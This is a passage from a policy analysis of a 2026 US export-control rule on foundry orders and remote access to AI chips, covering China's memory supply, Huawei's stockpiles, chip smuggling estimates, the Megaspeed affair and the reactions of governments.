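| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

On these estimates, 43 per cent of the computing power Huawei adds in 2026 depends on foreign HBM, and 14 per cent comes from chips with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, so the exact split is uncertain.

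Chinese supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is growing quickly from a low base. CXMT, the country's largest maker of working memory, used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI uses these forecasts in its model.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and all of the much smaller output of XMC, another Chinese producer. If that supply is enough for 240,000 Huawei chips, the rest of CXMT's HBM is enough for only about 70,000 similar chips from all other Chinese designers. Their share should grow in 2027. They would have enough HBM for about 300,000 chips that year, based on a rough interpolation of the wafer figures that allows five months from wafer to finished chip.

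The loss of foreign foundries is more serious for small designers than it appears from the processor figures alone, because a company that leaves Samsung for SMIC has to find a production line and also replace the HBM that Samsung could have put in the package.

One way around the shortage is to use slower memory, as Huawei does in the 950PR, which has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth. Slower memory works tolerably well for reading a user's prompt, because the processor does many calculations on each piece of data it loads. It slows down writing the answer more, because the processor has to load the model's weights again for every new word or part of a word.

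Packaging is less of an obstacle. Chinese companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for decades, and US controls don't cover much of the equipment for bonding dies on top of each other. The risk is with large products, because if a package with several processors and memory stacks fails, the manufacturer loses all the good parts inside it.

### Stockpiles

Huawei has relied partly on chips it bought before the controls tightened. In October 2025, TechInsights found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in several samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

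Huawei has probably used most of that stock. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 300,000 single-die 910Bs and 610,000 two-die 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, which would have taken about 1.5 million dies. It expects Huawei to make another 430,000 910Cs in 2026, which would take 860,000 more. The total of about 2.4 million is close to estimates of how many TSMC dies Huawei received through Sophgo, although SMIC made some of the dies used in these chips. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that the TSMC dies would run out within nine months, and in Epoch AI's model Huawei uses up the rest in 2026.

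Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls. If Huawei got 80 per cent of them, as Epoch AI assumes, the others got about 2.6 million. At four stacks per chip, that would be enough for 650,000 chips, but these companies have been using the stacks for two years. It is unclear how many are left, or how many finished processors Iluvatar, Enflame and Kunlunxin had in stock on 19 November.

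### Nvidia chips

Chinese AI developers can also use American processors, which helps them but takes customers from Chinese chip designers. Legal sales of these processors were close to zero in late 2026, despite the policy that made H200 sales possible. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its fourth-quarter outlook.

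Smuggling has been more important. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a higher figure for China's total, 2.7 million H100-equivalents, which would make the median smuggling estimate about a quarter of it. Renting Nvidia chips abroad remains possible in data centres below the new licensing threshold, equivalent to about 760 H100s.

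### How much output depended on foreign foundries

Forecasts of Chinese AI chip production differ widely, partly because they count different things.

| Estimate | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all Huawei Ascend chips | 1.5 million chips | none in units |
| Bloomberg, Huawei's plan | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies across all Ascend chips | none |
| JP Morgan, Cambricon | 300,000 to 350,000 chips | 450,000 to 480,000 chips |
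| Bloomberg, Cambricon's target | 500,000 chips | none |

IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a plan for Huawei that would yield about 800,000 chips if each contains two dies. Epoch AI's figure is nearly twice as high. Much of the difference may come from the 750,000 units of the 950PR, which Huawei can build without HBM.

The JP Morgan figures for Cambricon come from Tom's Hardware. The bank expected Cambricon to get only 25,000 to 30,000 large chips from SMIC in 2025, but the company shipped about 116,000 AI chips that year. Cambricon may have sold older stock or smaller chips as well, or the bank may have forecast too few. The bank's 2027 forecast for Cambricon looks hard to reach with Chinese HBM alone, since it exceeds the roughly 300,000 chips that all designers other than Huawei could find memory for.

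Huawei may have trouble growing in 2027 as well. On the same interpolation, Chinese HBM would be enough for about 400,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips that year, less than half of Huawei's estimated total for 2026. To match its 2026 output, the company would have to add large numbers of chips with slower memory or smuggle more HBM. Huawei nonetheless expects its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026).

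These sources don't show how much production still came from TSMC and Samsung under the old exemptions, but the shipment figures allow an upper estimate. If foreign foundries made all of Kunlunxin's 116,000 chips, all of the roughly 300,000 from designers outside the top four, and the 100,000 that ByteDance wanted from Samsung in 2026, the total would be about half a million chips a year. At the highest TPP the rules allowed at 7 nm, those chips would add up to about 90,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of Huawei's estimated output in 2026.

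The real share was probably smaller, because several of these designers already used Chinese foundries. But it could have been larger if designers misstated their chips' performance. At a TPP of 5,900 each, half a million chips would equal about 190,000 H100s, or a fifth of Huawei's output. The calculation also uses 2025 shipments for most companies, some of which may have grown quickly since.

This sum excludes Huawei's older dies from TSMC. They were worth far more than the orders that TSMC and Samsung stopped in November, but Huawei had lost TSMC as a supplier two years earlier.

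### A serious loss or a small one?

The private equity manager quoted by 财经杂志 expects second-tier designers to face delays in trial production, trouble reaching mass production and uncertain revenue in 2027, and expects the gap between strong and weak companies to widen. A brokerage analyst told the magazine that investors were trading on the worst possible outcome, which evidence from the industry did not support.

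Share prices are a poor guide to what Chinese chip designers can still do. On 25 November, Biren's shares fell 24.7 per cent and Iluvatar's fell 18.5 per cent. Yet Biren uses Chinese suppliers for manufacturing and packaging, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*, so the rule should hardly affect its production directly. Miao attributes Biren's fall partly to its shareholder structure and to doubts about whether AI computing power would remain scarce. Less than a week later, investors were buying shares in Chinese makers of chip equipment, memory and packaging, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*.

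Iluvatar and Enflame both said on 20 November that business was normal and that they were working with Chinese suppliers. In the statements Yicai Global reported, neither company said which foundry makes its current chips. Enflame said it is developing chips with a domestic supply chain, which suggests that its move to Chinese suppliers isn't finished.

The brokerage analyst seems more accurate about China's total supply of AI computing power in 2026. Even on generous assumptions, the exempted orders were a small part of that supply, and Miao does not expect the rule to disrupt deliveries on existing orders in the short term. The private equity manager's warning is more convincing for Iluvatar, Enflame and perhaps Kunlunxin and ByteDance. If one of them had planned its next processor around TSMC or Samsung and BIS refuses a licence, it could lose more than a year, and would then have to compete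 with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and CXMT's memory.

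## Arguments over the rule and the responses of governments

Members of Congress had been asking BIS to tighten its foundry controls since June 2026, and by August the Commerce Department was planning controls on rented computing power. The department issued both sets of controls in one rule in mid-November, days after a scandal at Nvidia and just before President Trump travelled to Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific summit.

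### Why November

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The scandal may explain the rule's timing, but most of the rule's content predates it. In late August, AsiaAI.FYI's *U.S. Cloud Controls* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department wanted to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips through foreign cloud services, and that regulations would follow in the autumn. Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, calls the rule "long-awaited".

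Days after BIS issued its guidance of 31 May, former State Department official Chris McGuire warned that a front company for a Chinese firm could still order custom chips from a foundry such as TSMC. On 8 June, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked BIS to deal with custom chip orders from Chinese companies' subsidiaries, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times, *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). Warren and Moolenaar wrote their own letters in July and August.

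BIS had known about the foundry problem for five months, and probably nobody wrote a 132-page rule from scratch in the few days after Huang resigned, though the scandal may have hastened its release. BIS dated its press release to a Sunday and, unusually, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS gives no reason for this. The White House may have taken over a draft that it thought BIS was too slow to issue, but that is a guess.

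The summit between Trump and Xi Jinping may also have motivated the rule. China first criticised the rule on 17 November, hours before Trump was due in Shenzhen, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Washington may have wanted something to bargain with, since it can loosen an interim rule without asking Congress, or it may have wanted to look firm at home before the two leaders met. There is no direct evidence for either motive.

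### The Huang and Megaspeed affairs

Stan reports that Huang resigned in the week before the rule came out, after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of the data-centre company Megaspeed. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) cites reports alleging that Alice Huang helped to arrange $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Johnson calls Megaspeed a Chinese company, although its headquarters are in Singapore. The location of its ultimate parent would also matter for US export controls.

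The Justice and Commerce Departments have confirmed less than this. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives their account of the inquiry:

- 2024: The Commerce Department opened an investigation after it found signs that someone might be diverting chips.
- May 2025: It asked Nvidia for records.
- June 2025: Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore together with local law-enforcement officials, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

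The Justice Department's statement did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing. Senior Democrats on two House committees want to know whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. They gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick until 1 December to supply documents.

Reports also differ on what Megaspeed is suspected of. Stan writes that US officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips, while McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes a suspicion that it sold Chinese companies remote access to them. Sending such chips to China without a licence was already illegal, but BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export. The November rule therefore mainly changes the legal position of companies that rent it out.

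A business of the reported size, $12 billion, would certainly exceed the new threshold for data centres. The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost around $23 million at $30,000 each, or about 0.2 per cent of the $12 billion.

Neither suspicion involves a foundry making chips designed by a Chinese company. The Megaspeed case is therefore a reason for the data-centre provisions but not for the foundry provisions. At most, it sped up a rule that contained both.

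### Whether BIS closed a real loophole

Moolenaar praised the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes", but the House Select Committee on China published his statement as a response to the controls on remote access. Banks and Kim made the better case for the foundry provisions, arguing that export controls "offer no meaningful protection" if a company can get around them by placing an order with the world's most advanced foundry.

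The Sophgo affair shows that this can happen on a large scale. Even under the transistor checks that followed, foundries still relied on customers' performance figures for small AI chips, and such figures had already caused BIS trouble. Its 2022 controls relied partly on the speed at which chips exchange data, and manufacturers could understate that speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could change later, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

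The main reply is that the loophole was small for Chinese designers that obeyed the rules. They could get only modest AI chips from TSMC or Samsung, and on a generous estimate the combined performance of those chips was about a tenth that of Huawei's output.

The rule also goes further than its supporters had asked. McGuire and Warren were worried about front companies, Banks and Kim about overseas subsidiaries, and Moolenaar about unpackaged dies going to unapproved designers outside China. As reported, none of them asked BIS to stop TSMC from making television chips for an openly Chinese designer. BIS has closed the transistor-check route most completely to customers who did not hide their identity, and a well-disguised front company in Japan can still use it.

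### Helping China's chip industry

Chinese state media argue that US controls strengthen the industry they are meant to hold back. The state-run Global Times promoted a commentary headlined "Higher walls, stronger innovation" below its report *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

However, China's government had already set a goal in 2014 of building a world-leading chip industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030, the Congressional Research Service notes. Washington only began to strengthen its controls on advanced chips in 2018, so Beijing would probably have subsidised its foundries even without them.

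Subsidies do not make private companies place orders with Chinese foundries. If TSMC is cheaper and better, a Chinese designer has good reason to stay there, even if the government would prefer it to use a domestic foundry. The controls remove that choice, giving Chinese foundries customers and production experience that subsidies alone might not have brought.

How much new customers help a Chinese foundry depends on what limits it. For 7 nm AI chips, a new customer mostly has to wait for production lines and high-bandwidth memory, so total output barely rises at first, though the extra demand may encourage investment. At 28 nm, Chinese foundries have capable processes and can add capacity much more easily, so a television-chip designer that has to go back to 28 nm can choose one of them instead of TSMC.

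TSMC's halt may affect roughly $2 billion in quarterly sales. Half of that would equal almost a third of SMIC's revenue, but SMIC's gain will be smaller because much of it would be for chips that SMIC cannot yet make in quantity.

The argument is therefore stronger for consumer chips than for AI chips. This is a problem for BIS, because a narrower rule could have held back AI chips without sending orders for ordinary chips to Chinese foundries.

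Both sides often cite Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. The phone came out in 2023 with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, although US controls were supposed to keep Chinese foundries from getting that far. CSIS treats it as the most dramatic sign that Washington had underestimated China's ability to find workarounds. The controls didn't stop SMIC from reaching 7 nm, but the phone's release isn't enough to determine whether they sped up or slowed its progress.

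### Policing owners and shipping routes

Chinese companies have long found indirect ways to get restricted chips. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that several AI companies obtained chips through intermediaries, and that iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List, rented access to Nvidia's A100 through third parties. CSIS said this raised questions about Washington's long-term ability to enforce its controls.

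The foundry provisions are the easier half of the rule to enforce. Only a handful of companies outside China can make chips at 16/14 nm or below, and all of them want to keep buying American machines. BIS can pressure each one directly, and TSMC's new checks on shareholders and shipping routes suggest that this works.

Data centres are harder to monitor because there are so many of them in so many countries, and rented computing power does not pass through customs. Companies could also stay under the threshold of 12 million TPP by splitting their computing between sites, because BIS adds up separate data centres only if their operators run them as a unified whole. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s in each of ten unlinked data centres, for a total of 7,500, without any site exceeding the threshold, provided the sites had no other customers from China or the other D:5 countries. Training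 one large model across such sites would be slow and difficult, but the company could easily use them to run finished models. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites as key issues for public comments.

BIS also needs help from foreign governments. It threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. Such threats matter less to a government that buys few advanced chips or doubts Washington will act on them.

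### No comments before the rule took effect

Companies could not comment on the rule before it applied to them. Johnson, citing the American Action Forum, a policy institute, writes that government agencies often use interim final rules for emergencies. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export controls from the normal duty to consult the public first and from most court review under administrative law. A company would therefore struggle to overturn the rule solely because the public was not consulted.

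BIS's usual reason is to prevent stockpiling, and Chinese companies did stockpile high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls.

This reason is weaker for foundry orders than for finished goods. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, so an order placed on the first day of a 60-day comment period would not have been ready by the end. Customers could still have collected chips already in production, which might be worth a lot to an AI designer. They could also have placed more orders during the months BIS needed to read the comments before issuing a final rule. Lawmakers had been discussing the foundry loophole in public since June, so an attentive Chinese designer already had a warning.

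BIS could have applied the change to large chips at once and asked for comments on small ones, since hoarding television chips adds little AI computing power. A comment period would also have let foundries explain which harmless products the rule would catch.

### Foundries got harsher terms than data centres

Much of the early criticism treats the rule as a single measure, but BIS was noticeably gentler with data centres.

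| | Foundry provisions | Data-centre provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Time to adjust | None, except 30 days for some goods in transit | 90 days for existing services |
| Licence applications | Presumption of denial for nearly all chips shipped to China from abroad | Case-by-case review |
| Lower limit | None for Chinese designers | 12 million TPP |
| Exemption for harmless uses | None | Systems that recommend products and posts |

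The rule gives 90 days to obtain licences only to data centres that already supply Chinese customers, but Johnson writes that companies with pending chip sales have 90 days to obtain them.

BIS exempted recommendation systems because they "do not pose the same national security threat", which could also be said of television chips. Buyers can also easily lie about using processors for recommendation systems, since a data centre can use the same processors to train a language model. BIS addresses this risk through reporting and checks on customers. It has not explained why a similar arrangement would not work for small consumer chips, whose size a foundry can measure.

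Data-centre companies have different complaints, some of them serious. The control still applies to a chip after its sale, according to Morrison Foerster. A data centre that lawfully bought its processors for European customers needs a licence if it later supplies Chinese customers above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export. The control also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers, whatever their share of the server's value.

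The firm most sharply criticises BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deals with Chinese customers, which it calls significant but "contestable". Data-centre companies could point to BIS's earlier position on renting. If BIS now considers some of those deals illegal, it could still seek penalties for recent ones. A foundry that relied on a transistor check before 19 November is in a much safer position, since the regulations expressly allowed this.

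### China's warnings

On 17 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the controls economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is China's usual term for applying American law to business abroad.

The commerce ministry was more specific on the same day, saying China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on going its own way, but asking Washington to return to consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the threat as conditional on the US enforcing the curbs. Both ministries accused Washington of departing from what the two sides had agreed. The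 rule took effect two days later.

Neither ministry mentioned foundries. Both were answering questions about remote access and the five added countries, and the news about TSMC and Samsung did not come out until 19 November.

China had reacted to American measures three times in the preceding months, with varying force:

- On 4 June, after BIS's guidance on Chinese subsidiaries, the commerce ministry urged Washington to correct its "erroneous practices".
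- On 22 June, China imposed export controls on ten American companies, among them the rare-earth producer MP Materials, in response to a Pentagon blacklist. Kok (2026), in *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*, describes the move as tit for tat.
- On 5 August, after US restrictions on goods ranging from cotton to drones, China tightened controls on drone parts going to the United States, put seven American organisations on its countermeasure list and opened a security investigation into imported office printers and copiers, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026).

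In the one case that concerned chip exports, Beijing seems to have responded only with statements. By early December it also appeared not to have carried out its November threat. Hopes for the Trump–Xi talks may partly explain this restraint. Retaliating against TSMC or Samsung would also be risky, because Chinese phone makers and carmakers need those companies' chips and some suspended Chinese orders could still get licences.

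### Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore

Taiwan's government was already considering much stricter limits on AI chip sales to China in June, before the November rule, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). The plan targeted diverted hardware, such as servers with Nvidia chips. Unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were not a crime in Taiwan, so a Taiwanese intermediary could break US law without facing a matching criminal charge at home.

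The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that Taiwan's leaders had expressed discomfort about restricting an industry that made its stock market the world's fifth largest. Since June 2025, however, Taiwan has required its firms to get government permission to supply Huawei or SMIC.

ETNews reported that South Korea's chip industry had concerns about the rule, but the government in Seoul has to be careful because Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China that need American equipment. In 2025 the US replaced the companies' standing permission to import that equipment with annual approvals. A public quarrel over Samsung's foundry orders could put the much larger memory business at risk.

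The Straits Times reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country could help the US check how AI chips are used and would not let companies get around export controls. His offer is consistent with the joint inspection of June 2025. But it concerns chips in data centres and does not help a Singaporean chip designer that has lost its exemption. Such a designer needs an American licence or approved status, which Singapore's government cannot grant.

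### Congress and the White House

On 12 November, before the rule appeared, a group of senators urged the Commerce Department to act on remote access, smuggling and the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes. They cited estimates that China's best AI models were six to nine months behind American ones.

The rule deals with the first of these, may make the second harder, and seems not to affect the third. Export controls generally apply when goods leave the country, so a Chinese group's American subsidiary can buy processors for a data centre in Texas without an export licence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS explicit power over access through the cloud. Without such a law, BIS controlled the shipment and use of the chips instead of their rental.

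The other usual way to pass chip controls is through the annual defence bill, because Congress passes it every year. In October 2025 the Senate's version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their advanced processors to American buyers before selling them to China. Negotiators dropped it from the final bill that December. A month later BIS adopted a similar idea, making some exports to China conditional on not delaying American orders. Such provisions affect sales by Nvidia and AMD, but would not change Chinese designers' access to TSMC.

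A law would bind the administration more firmly than a rule that BIS can amend at any time. That matters because the White House has sent mixed signals. On 20 November Trump told reporters that the United States was not allowing data centres to go to other countries, and he promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that built them there. He gave no details and said he had not yet briefed his officials. The rule published on 19 November allows such data centres, with licences where required.
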